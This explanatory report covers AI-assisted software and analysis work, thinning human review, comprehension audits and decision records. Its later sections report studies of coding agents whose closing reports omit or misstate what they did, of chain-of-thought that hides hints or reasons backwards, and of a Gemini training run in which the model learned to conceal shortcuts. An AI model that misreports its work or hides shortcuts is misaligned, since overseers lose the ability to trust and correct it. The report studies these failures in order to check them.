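Short experiments cannot show what happens when a whole organisation works with AI for a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into the main code.

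By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI and cannot say how much of the rest AI caused.

Colleagues learn about one another's code largely by reviewing it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. Over the same period, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

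The change looks larger in absolute terms. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before the target, it later produced about 310. The number without a human reviewer rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People reviewed more changes in total than before (about 211 instead of 89), though they often approved them without comment. But the company was also building up a large amount of code that at most one person had looked at closely, and that person had usually not written it.

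He and colleagues did not test what anyone understood, so we can only infer that thinner review left developers knowing less about one another's work. Review seems to have thinned outside this company too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be giving less attention to everything, or many of the other changes may also have involved AI without leaving a trace.

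AI companies have gone further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic estimates that its AI system Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how often staff step in to help an agent, but neither publishes anything on what staff understand.

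### Does the lost knowledge matter?

Teams have never understood everything they rely on. Developers copied code from websites and used libraries they had not read long before AI could write code. Storey accepts this and argues only that a team's members must together understand enough to make changes safely. Some people she cites argue that a team can often do without that understanding, just as managers have always had to trust work they could not do themselves.

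If five people each write one part of a program, every part is unfamiliar to four of them, and that stays true if AI writes the code. Oertel and colleagues' figures suggest that the fifth person, who would have written the part, now understands it less well, though still much better than a colleague who has never seen it. The team therefore loses less than talk of "nobody understanding the code" suggests, but the loss affects the person everyone else asks about that part. Nobody has measured how large the loss is when an agent has worked for hours on something much bigger than a single method.

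The time saved may also be worth it. Oertel and colleagues' participants took about 14½ minutes to produce a program with AI and nearly 25 without it. Searching the code for errors took them only half a minute longer with AI, but they missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. This is an excellent trade-off for a small script that nobody will open again, but less so for a forecast that will be used for a long time.

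The best evidence against alarm is the code at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI found it no harder to maintain.

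But reverts count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they miss other defects, outages and slow damage to maintainability. A team that understands its system less may also take longer to notice that something is wrong. Late detection is an even bigger problem for other AI-built analyses than for software, where a bad change will often crash the program or annoy a customer. A revenue forecast with the wrong churn rate runs without crashing, and may not look wrong until revenue falls short of it.

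The experiments suggest that people tend to know code less well when AI has written much of it for them. It is still unknown whether teams make worse decisions as a result.

### How to measure what a team knows

All of these experiments tested people one at a time, and individual scores cannot show what a team knows. Suppose four people each correctly answer five out of ten questions about their forecast, for an average score of 50%. If they all know the same five answers, the team cannot answer the other five questions. If their knowledge is spread evenly, the team can answer all ten, with two people able to answer each.

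Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit for AI companies that is close to a test of the whole team. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Those questioned may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For every important aspect, such as the design or the reasons for a change, at least one of them must give an adequate answer. They must also have understood it when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit does not help. Nobody has to explain a neural network's inner workings beyond what the field generally understands.

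Auditors could examine a random sample of the team's work instead of all of it. If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of catching a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. No company has tried the scheme yet.

A team passes an audit of this kind if one person can answer every question, even though it would be in serious trouble if that person left. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the other members know whom to ask. A fuller test would question each member separately, without AI, about the assumptions, the likely effect of a change, the reasons for the main choices and who knows most about each part. The answers would show which questions nobody can answer, which only one person can answer, and whether people would take their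 questions to the right colleague.

Questions about the effect of a change are especially useful because the team can check the answers. Each member predicts in writing what next year's revenue would be if churn rose to 3%, and then somebody runs the forecast.

To find out whether AI causes a loss of team knowledge, researchers would have to assign whole teams to different ways of working and test them again weeks or months later, ideally after a difficult change or a member's departure. This would be expensive, because each team counts as only one observation. Even the 802 developers in He and colleagues' study all worked for one company.

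Tavantzis and colleagues also call for measures of team understanding, and they advise organisations not to use the scores to judge individuals. People who expect a low score to count against them have a good reason to hide the gaps that the test is meant to find.

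## What should a shared record of an AI-built analysis contain?

Questioning a team may reveal that nobody knows why a forecast uses a 2% churn rate, but the team can recover the reason only if someone wrote it down. The machine-learning team that Lindley and colleagues followed rarely wrote down the reasons for a decision or the alternatives it had rejected. These stayed in the memories of the people who had been at the meeting. Anyone who had missed it often found out by asking, which left nothing in writing for the next person.

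A shared record of an AI-built analysis should let that next person answer seven questions:

- Purpose and permitted use: what decision is the analysis for, and what should nobody use it for?
- Sources: which data went in, and what period do they cover?
- Assumptions: what does the result take for granted, who answers for each assumption, and what is the evidence?
- Choices: what did the team or the agent choose, what did they reject, and why?
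- Checks: who tested what, and what has nobody tested?
- Known limits: where is the result likely to be wrong?
- Reopening: what event should make the team decide again?

Naming an owner for each assumption matters more when an agent built the analysis. The agent may have chosen the churn rate, but a person will have to defend the budget based on it, so a person must be responsible for that rate. "Evidence: none" is an acceptable entry because reviewers can then see what to check first. The record also notes permitted uses because people reuse analyses. A forecast that is suitably cautious for a budget may be far too cautious as a sales target.

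### Older methods and what they miss

Designers have tried to record their reasoning systematically since at least 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS. IBIS is a method and needs no computer, despite its name. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) describe its parts in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*. An issue is a question that people are debating, a position is a proposed answer, and arguments count for or against a position. The resolution is the decision about which answers to accept. On a map of the churn debate, the issue would be which rate to use, and the positions would be 2% and 3%. The billing fault would be an argument against 3%.

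Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, identified two gaps in IBIS. It could not show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it left out every question that nobody debated. His version counts all design questions as issues, debated or not, and links two issues whenever the answer to one affects the answer to the other. Nobody designing a kitchen argues about the size of the family, for example, but the layout depends on it.

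Questions that nobody debates are a bigger problem when an agent builds the analysis, because it can settle dozens of them without anyone noticing that there was a choice. The heads of finance and sales, for example, disagree about churn, but both their forecasts also assume that nobody new will subscribe, and neither manager has mentioned that assumption.

A notation called QOC, for questions, options and criteria, compares the possible answers more methodically. The team lists the options under each question and rates each one against a set of criteria. Last year's 2% would score badly for being up to date, and last quarter's 3% for being free of one-off events. A QOC diagram shows the options but not how the discussion went, so a reader cannot tell who argued for what. It also needs real alternatives. Buckingham Shum (1995) studied designers using QOC and concluded that laying out competing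 options does not suit people who are developing a single complex option in depth. Someone who asks an agent for a forecast and then spends the afternoon refining it is working this way.

Many software teams use plain prose instead. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post by Michael Nygard, proposed the architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages about a single decision. The file has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old file, marks it as superseded and points to the replacement. Nygard wanted to keep newcomers from having to blindly accept or reverse a decision because they don't know the reason for it.

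*Architecture Decision Record*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests using short decision records outside software architecture too. For a forecast, Nygard's original template needs separate fields for rejected options, the owner of each assumption, and the event that should reopen the decision. Nygard didn't include such an event because he expected changes in a project's context to make clear when an old decision needed another look. That may work for developers who see the code every day, but a budget forecast can go untouched for months while churn rises.

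Project managers often keep an assumption log, a table that lists each of a plan's assumptions and the person responsible for it. A careful log would include the assumption about new subscribers. But a row that reads "churn: 2%, head of finance" doesn't show that anybody proposed 3%.

Provenance standards cover the history of files and steps. The best known is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published as a recommendation in 2013. PROV describes this history using three categories: entities, such as datasets and charts; activities, which are the steps that use and produce entities; and agents, which bear some responsibility for the activities. In PROV, an agent can be a person or an organisation as well as software, so the term is broader than in the rest of this subject.

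In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance record lets her trace the chart to a table of figures grouped by region, and the table to a government dataset and a list of regions. She also learns that Derek grouped the figures and drew the chart on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. Betty now knows which files to compare and whom to ask.

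She does not know why Derek grouped the figures as he did. PROV can record that somebody followed a set procedure, but it has no core term for a reason or a rejected alternative. In the churn dispute, a PROV record would link the 3% forecast to last quarter's cancellations and to the head of sales, but not to the billing fault, because the colleague in customer support never recorded the fault in any file.

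### A completed record for the subscriber forecast

The record below uses Nygard's format with the missing parts added. It continues the invented example of the company with 10,000 subscribers, and is set after the managers and their colleague from customer support have met.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and status | Decision 14: churn rate for the 2027 budget. Accepted on 9 November 2026 by the heads of finance and sales. The rate itself remains in dispute. |
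| Purpose and permitted use | To estimate 2027 revenue from current subscribers so that finance can set the budget. Not for sales targets or statements to investors. |
| Sources | Accounts for 2025; cancellations for July to September 2026. Links to both files, the agent's code and the log of its run. |
| Assumptions | The price stays at £50 a month. Owner: head of sales. Evidence: current price list.<br>Nobody new subscribes. Owner: head of finance. Evidence: none; a deliberately cautious choice.<br>Churn is the same every month. Owner: head of finance. Evidence: none. |
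| Dispute | 2% a month (finance), from the 2025 accounts. Leaves 7,847 subscribers after a year. Objection: the figure is old.<br>3% a month (sales), from 900 cancellations last quarter. Leaves 6,938. Objection: customer support says a billing fault, now fixed, caused some of them. Nobody knows how many. |
| Decision and reasons | Budget on 2%, but hold back £325,000 of spending, which is the revenue the company would lose at 3%. The latest quarter may be abnormal, and the reserve covers the company if it is not. |
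| Rejected alternatives | Budgeting on 3%: makes permanent cuts because of one doubtful quarter.<br>Splitting the difference at 2.5%: nobody has evidence for it.<br>Waiting for more data: the budget is due on 16 November. |
| Checks | A finance analyst recalculated both forecasts by hand on 6 November. Nobody has checked the cancellations file for duplicates. |
| Known limits | Ignores seasonal changes. Some customers affected by the fault would have left anyway. |
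| Reopen if | Customer support finds that the fault affected fewer than 150 of the 900 customers who left (count due 30 November), or more than 2.5% of subscribers leave in any month of 2027. The head of finance watches both. |

Both reopening conditions come from the same calculation. At 2% a month, a company with about 10,000 subscribers would expect to lose 600 in a quarter, so finance's figure is right only if the fault explains about 300 of the 900 cancellations. If the fault explains fewer than 150, churn without it was above 2.5% a month, which is closer to the figure from sales.

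A single month's cancellations should also be fairly informative. The company would expect to lose 200 of its 10,000 subscribers at 2% and 300 at 3%. If customers leave independently, the standard deviation at 2% is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14. Chance would then very rarely produce a loss of more than 250, which is at least 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Real customers do not leave independently, since a rival's special offer might tempt away many at once, so such a month would be a reason to meet again but would not prove that sales was right.

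Suppose that the head of operations missed the meeting and opens the record in January. She has seen last quarter's cancellations and thinks the budget is far too optimistic. She can see in the dispute entry that the managers knew about the 3% figure and why they doubted it. She can see in the decision entry that they set money aside in case the figure was right, so she doesn't need to press for a cut to cover the same risk. She can recalculate the 6,938 from the starting number and the rate. She can also see that customer support's count was due on 30 November, so she should first ask what the result was.

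The record cannot show everything she might want to know, such as whether the head of sales was happy with the compromise or just tired of arguing. Her reading also does not give the group common ground, because the others do not know that she has read it. A short comment with her name and her question about the count would fix that.

Without such a record, catching up can take a long time. In an experience report for the Agile Alliance, an association for software teams, Joe Runde recalls spending his first two months at IBM sifting through requirements and chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what his team could build. His colleague Michael Keeling says the team had been making many decisions "in a vacuum" when he came across Nygard's post.

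### Does documentation work?

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies of how people write and use such documents. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with any evidence of their own. Most of the others offered only a worked example to show that the form could be filled in. Winecoff and Bogen found limited evidence that documentation directly improves governance.

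One of the studies gave some of its 23 participants a description of a dataset as well as the data. Those participants were more likely than the others to notice ethical problems without prompting, but both groups struggled to plan what to do about them. Documentation may therefore help people spot problems even if it does little to help solve them.

Documentation was often poor because employers seldom rewarded good documentation and the people who wrote it were often not those who benefited. Writers copied text from earlier projects, sometimes describing the wrong system, and left out what their own team already knew. Those who waited until the end of a project had forgotten details and had to reconstruct them. Fewer than 30% of public model cards (short descriptions of AI models) included any evaluation results.

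Readers also had difficulties. In one study, many non-technical readers could not correctly identify what a model was for after using its documentation. Practitioners often skimmed a document and then arranged to talk to somebody, which is sensible. After five minutes with the churn record, a reader can ask customer support about the fault instead of asking finance to explain the whole forecast.

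This research is mostly about documenting AI systems and their training data, not the analyses that AI systems produce. The findings about people probably still apply, since a finance team has much the same reasons to forget, copy and cut corners. But a model card's readers may be strangers who will use the model in ways its writers cannot foresee. The churn record has a handful of readers and supports one main decision, so its writers can say more precisely what it is for and what would make it wrong. However, many AI-built analyses are soon out of use, so a record has less time to be worth the work of writing it.

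*Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) summarises a 1996 study by Laurent Karsenty in which designers reusing an old mechanical design had documents that gave the reasons behind it. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. Some of the unanswered questions were about how the device carried out its functions. Written reasons are useful, but people also need to be able to examine the analysis itself.

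### The cost of recording reasons

The main objection to recording reasons is that it takes a lot of work and few people read the result. In 1994, Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond surveyed methods for mapping arguments and found rather weak evidence that the methods were usable or useful, given how much effort had gone into building software for them. *Design rationale* (2008) reports that after over 30 years of research, it was still uncertain whether the value of recorded reasons would justify the effort of collecting them, and many projects had received little or no evaluation.

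Early attempts to record reasoning were discouraging. Between 1970 and 1980, organisations including the United Nations and the West German parliament tried IBIS, but according to Fischer and colleagues none of the systems got beyond the pilot stage. In 1985, McCall asked two classes of about 20 design students each to record their reasoning while they designed a shopping centre. Once they started drawing the buildings, it was practically impossible to get them to continue recording. A physician whom the researchers had hired to test their software did produce the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health policy in 11 weeks, but he had no other product to finish, as most people do.

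The notation can distract people from the design. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC to about a dozen software designers in 20 minutes, then gave them 15 minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. Of their remarks, 31% were about the notation, such as whether something was an option or a criterion, compared with 24% about alternative designs. Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave feedback had used QOC again. Most said they had lacked the opportunity, and their managers had not encouraged it, so the notation may not be the only reason.

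Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, call this the capture problem. Someone has to separate ideas that people expressed together, then classify, name and link them without disrupting the meeting. No designer will do this well solely to help some unknown person in the future. They propose making the record useful to the people in the room. In Dialogue Mapping, which Jeffrey Conklin developed from IBIS, a facilitator draws a map of the discussion where everyone can see it. People can correct it at once, and they know that the group has heard their view.

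Much of this objection applies more to elaborate notations than to a page of ordinary sentences. The evidence for short records is also thin. Cognitect reported that the six to ten developers who had joined projects with decision records all appreciated the context, but they were giving feedback to the company promoting the idea, only about three months after the practice began.

AI could change the balance, because an agent can transcribe a meeting and draft a decision record in minutes, so nobody has to do that work for a stranger's benefit. Storey lists AI-assisted meeting capture among the emerging practices for recording what a team intends. But she warns against having AI write explanations that nobody on the team has thought through, because they give "the appearance of understanding" and make it harder to notice that actual understanding is missing. She treats the matter as unsettled.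 Some practitioners want AI to bring out what a team knows but has not written down, while others think documentation is valuable mainly for what people learn by producing it.

Having an agent write the record also shifts work to its readers. If an agent produces 20 pages for every analysis and eight people each need half an hour to read them, the record takes four hours of staff time. More likely, they will not read it. Buckingham Shum and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a team could film every design meeting with little effort and still not have a useful archive. Lindley and colleagues had a similar problem in their own working environment, which held transcripts of 186 meetings. The amount of material made it hard to tell what the team and its agents were currently working from.

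The best compromise is for software and people each to record the information they have. Winecoff and Bogen recommend automatically extracting facts such as the size of a dataset or the software used, and having people supply the motives, the reasons for choosing a method and the names of those responsible. In the churn record, software could fill in the sources and link to the agent's run. Automatic entries need some care, because an error in one can return with every update. The managers should write up the dispute and the decision themselves, or at least correct a draft until each of them could defend it from memory. An agent's account of its own choices needs separate checking, since it may not match what the agent did.

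Storey mentions another view, that teams can reconstruct whatever they need to know when they need it. AI makes this more plausible, at least for what a piece of code does. An agent could read the forecast's code next year and report that it uses 2%. But it could not learn from the code that customer support had mentioned a billing fault.

### What is worth recording

A team should write down a choice if a different choice could change the decision and a competent colleague could not recover the reason from the data, the code or the provenance. The colour of a chart doesn't need recording because it could not change the decision. The £50 price matters a great deal, but anyone can find it in the price list, so a link is enough. The billing fault could move the budget by £325,000 and only one person remembers it, so it is worth spending ten minutes on the day of the meeting to write it down.

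When it isn't obvious which choices could change the decision, an agent can rerun the forecast with each assumption set to a plausible alternative and list the ones that shift revenue by more than, say, £50,000. This will turn up influential numbers that nobody has discussed, but it will miss anything the agent left out of the forecast, such as a rival's plan to cut its prices. Someone still has to ask the people who know the customers what is missing.

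## Can an AI's own account of its assumptions go into the record?

An agent's account of the assumptions behind its analysis may not describe what happened, since the agent writes it after finishing the work. Asking the agent is the quickest way to fill in the assumptions in a decision record, and a fluent answer such as "I took the churn rate from last quarter's cancellations" can look ready to paste in as evidence.

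An agent can leave three kinds of evidence about an assumption:

- The log lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results.
- Its working reasoning is the text it wrote on the way to an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.
- A later explanation is anything it writes about the work afterwards, whether in a closing report or in reply to a question.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the software around the agent, not the agent itself, records each action in the log as it happens. For the sales forecast, a log could show that the agent opened the cancellations file and then ran code with a monthly rate of 0.03, but not why it preferred last quarter to last year. The log would also omit the assumption that nobody new subscribes, because leaving new subscribers out is not an action.

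The working reasoning might fill both gaps, if the agent wrote that the 2025 accounts looked old or that it had no data on new customers. But it cannot show that the agent wrote down everything that affected its choice. A later explanation can cover anything a colleague thinks to ask about, including new subscribers, but on its own it shows only what the agent wrote when asked.

A team may not have all three. Only 670 of the 5,851 programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any working reasoning, and the entries were probably summaries, since their median length was 40 characters. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that getting an accurate picture from a log also takes work.

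### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent finishes, many people read only its closing report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Any short report must leave most things out, but the bigger problem for a record is that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. An agent might plan to exclude customers affected by the billing fault, find no way to identify them, continue without excluding them, and then write a report that implies it did.

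*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that answers to questions about a task were 39 to 49 percentage points less accurate when the reader had only the agent's report instead of the full record. Omissions from the report were the largest cause for every agent compared.

Some reports are also wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the same sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). It counts a claim as unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the records establish, so some of these claims may have been true.

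They also classified 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected. Most overstated how well the work had gone, but 25 presented an unproven cause as a fact. In one case, an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that part of an audio program might not be receiving sound, but the agent stated as fact in its final report that this part carried no sound. The same mistake would turn "a billing fault may explain some cancellations" into "a billing fault explains the rise", which would justify a bigger budget.

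An AI system can do some of this checking. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure based on their list of typical problems, it caught 87%, and about one alarm in eleven was false. A smaller model did less well in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. It judged that the log supported 67% of a sample of claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Both studies used the same public collection of programming sessions, so they are not independent, and neither shows how well agents report on a forecast.

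### Does the reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Working reasoning seems more promising because the agent writes it before the result is final, but the first experiments were discouraging. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the right answer always came first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the models then often picked the first option themselves, but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task.

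Those systems are long obsolete, but researchers still use the basic method. They plant a hint in a question, such as an answer that the user favours, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the scoring, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

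Young also searched the text for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A team that saves only the answer may discard the most useful evidence.

Many influences on an agent that analyses data will come from files, not from the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model received clues to the user's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. For answers that matched those preferences, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer.

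All 15 models mentioned this less often in their reasoning when the clue came through a tool than through a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Models also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools in only seven of the 15, and telling them that somebody would monitor their reasoning made little difference. If the project folder holds an email in which the head of finance hopes for low churn, the agent might choose 2% partly for that reason and never record the reason.

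A model can also reason backwards from an expected answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers who traced the model's internal workings found that it had chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. An agent told that the board expects about £392,000 a month by the end of the year could similarly work back to 2% churn, then use last year's accounts to justify it.

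The same paper notes an objection that hint tests can overstate the problem, which seems fair, since reasoning can leave out one influence and still be right about the others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, a team can put more trust in the steps of a long calculation than in a model's stated reasons for choosing 2% over 3%, because the model could make that choice without writing anything.

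### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally made a model's reasoning less informative. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model failed to mention 36.4% of the shortcuts it took, up from 11.2%.

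Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any product. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while mentions of shortcuts fell. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

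Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving, but would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 36 at the end. Mentions of shortcuts are useful to a reader only while the model tends to write them when it takes one. Once training discourages these mentions, their absence may mean only that the model has learned to leave them out.

A team does not train its agent, but it can lose information in a similar way by telling the agent to leave doubts out of its notes, or by tidying the notes before filing them. For example, a reviewer needs to see an entry like "Tried 3%, looked too pessimistic, went back to 2%." If the team tidied it to "Churn: 2%, from the 2025 accounts", the entry would look more professional, but no one would question it.

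### Checks that do not rely on the agent's word

The simplest check is to look for the assumption in the code or data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half the connections from a small neural network and reported that its energy use was about 596 picojoules. The results file had 1,191.4, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the figure in its text because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections, and none of its code had produced the lower number. Anyone who compared the text with the results file could have found the discrepancy.

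But a number in the code may have no effect. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the results. The page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. A person who read only the edited line would have believed the agent.

Changing the input and running the analysis again avoids this problem. Suppose the agent explains that the sales forecast calculates churn from the cancellations file. Somebody copies the project and changes only last quarter's total in that file, from 900 to 600. If the explanation is right, the monthly rate falls to 600 ÷ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 2%, and the forecast should change.

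| Run | Cancellations in the file | Subscribers after 12 months | Revenue in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 6,938 | £346,900 |
| Rerun, if the forecast uses the file | 600 | 7,847 | £392,350 |
| Rerun, if it does not | 600 | 6,938 | £346,900 |

If the rerun still gives 6,938, the forecast doesn't use the file. The agent may have calculated the 3% rate from the file once and then typed it into the code, so its explanation could be partly true. But customer support is about to count how many cancellations the billing fault caused, and the team now knows that correcting the file won't fix the forecast.

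This rerun tests how the forecast uses the rate, not why the agent chose it. To test the reason, the team has to change something the agent saw, such as the email from finance, and have it do the task again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on many puzzling answers from AI models. In one, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. They needed 30 attempts at each version because a model's answers vary even when its input stays the same, so a single rerun of an agent proves little.

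Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another AI system predict which changes would matter, so looking inside the model cannot yet replace the experiment.

Another check is to ask a colleague who was not involved to reproduce the result from the record, without the chat or the code. This would expose a gap in the churn record, which has the company holding back £325,000 in case churn is 3%. A colleague who assumed that the company bills customers at the start of each month, before that month's departures, would get about £279,000. The £325,000 figure assumes billing after the departures, but nobody recorded that assumption.

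### Why it is still worth asking

None of this makes the agent's explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other AI systems then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

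(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the explanation adds 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Only this second case showed that the model was not following its stated preference.

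These were short judgements about a few facts, much simpler than building a forecast, but they still support treating an explanation as a lead to check. Asking an agent what it assumed may be the fastest way to learn that the forecast leaves out new subscribers, and a colleague can confirm this in a minute by looking for them in the code.

People also explain themselves after the fact. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that plans guide action only loosely and that people largely reconstruct the appearance of having followed one. The head of finance calls the assumption about new subscribers "a deliberately cautious choice", but may have overlooked it until somebody asked. Reviewers should therefore test important assumptions in the same way whether a person or an agent explained them. But the head of finance, unlike the agent, is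 accountable for the assumption.

### How to label the evidence

An entry in the record should tell the reader where it came from, with a link to the original text or file. For the sales forecast, the labels might look like this:

| Evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Logged action | Opened the cancellations file, then ran the forecast at 3% a month. |
| Working reasoning | Agent's working notes, possibly incomplete | "The 2025 accounts look old." |
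| Later explanation | Agent's explanation, unchecked | The forecast calculates churn from the cancellations file. |
| Rerun or reproduction | Tested, with name and date | Changed 900 cancellations to 600. The forecast did not move, so the rate is fixed in the code. |

In this example the test contradicts the explanation. The record should keep both, because the next person may well ask the agent the same question and get the same answer. An explanation that nobody has tested should stay marked as unchecked, however sensible it is, because someone who opens the record in January will have no other way to tell it from a fact.

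## Which kinds of artefact can people inspect and change together?

How many people can help test an analysis depends a good deal on its form. To find out whether the sales forecast used the cancellations file, somebody had to copy the project, change one number and run the code again. A programmer can do that in minutes, but the colleague in customer support who knows which number is wrong probably can't, and the head of finance would have to take someone's word for the result.

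An agent can deliver the same forecast in many forms, and asking for a different one costs little. The table compares seven of them.

| Form | Can people see the assumptions? | Can a non-specialist change one? | Does the effect show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | Only those that came up, scattered through the conversation | Yes, by asking for another version | Yes, but only in that chat |
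| Report | Those the writer chose to state | The wording, but not the analysis | No |
| Spreadsheet | Yes for numbers in cells; formulas stay hidden until someone clicks on them | Yes | At once, if the formulas are sound |
| Computational notebook | Yes, for people who read code | Rarely, without an agent's help | After someone reruns the code |
| Causal diagram | What affects what, but not how strongly | Yes, with a pen | No; people have to reason it through |
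| Runnable simulation | Partly; many are in equations | Yes, for any value with a slider | Yes, as a new curve |
| Specification | Yes, if the writer included them | Yes | Only after someone rebuilds the analysis |

A spreadsheet does well on all three questions, provided the agent built it carefully. If the agent typed 2% directly into nine formulas, a manager who changes the cell labelled "churn" may update some totals and not others, with no warning on the screen. A computational notebook, which combines blocks of code, their results and written notes, has a similar problem. Changing the rate at the top does not update the chart at the bottom until someone reruns the code in between, so a colleague may find a chart that still reflects the old rate.

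Agents have made specifications much more useful for inspecting and changing an analysis together. A manager can change "2% a month" to "3% a month" in a page of plain English and have an agent quickly rebuild the forecast. But the new forecast may differ in other ways, since AI systems can produce different analyses from identical instructions. It helps to have the agent first rebuild the forecast a few times from the unchanged specification. If forecast revenue varies by £20,000 across those rebuilds, the team cannot confidently attribute a £15,000 change to the manager's edit.

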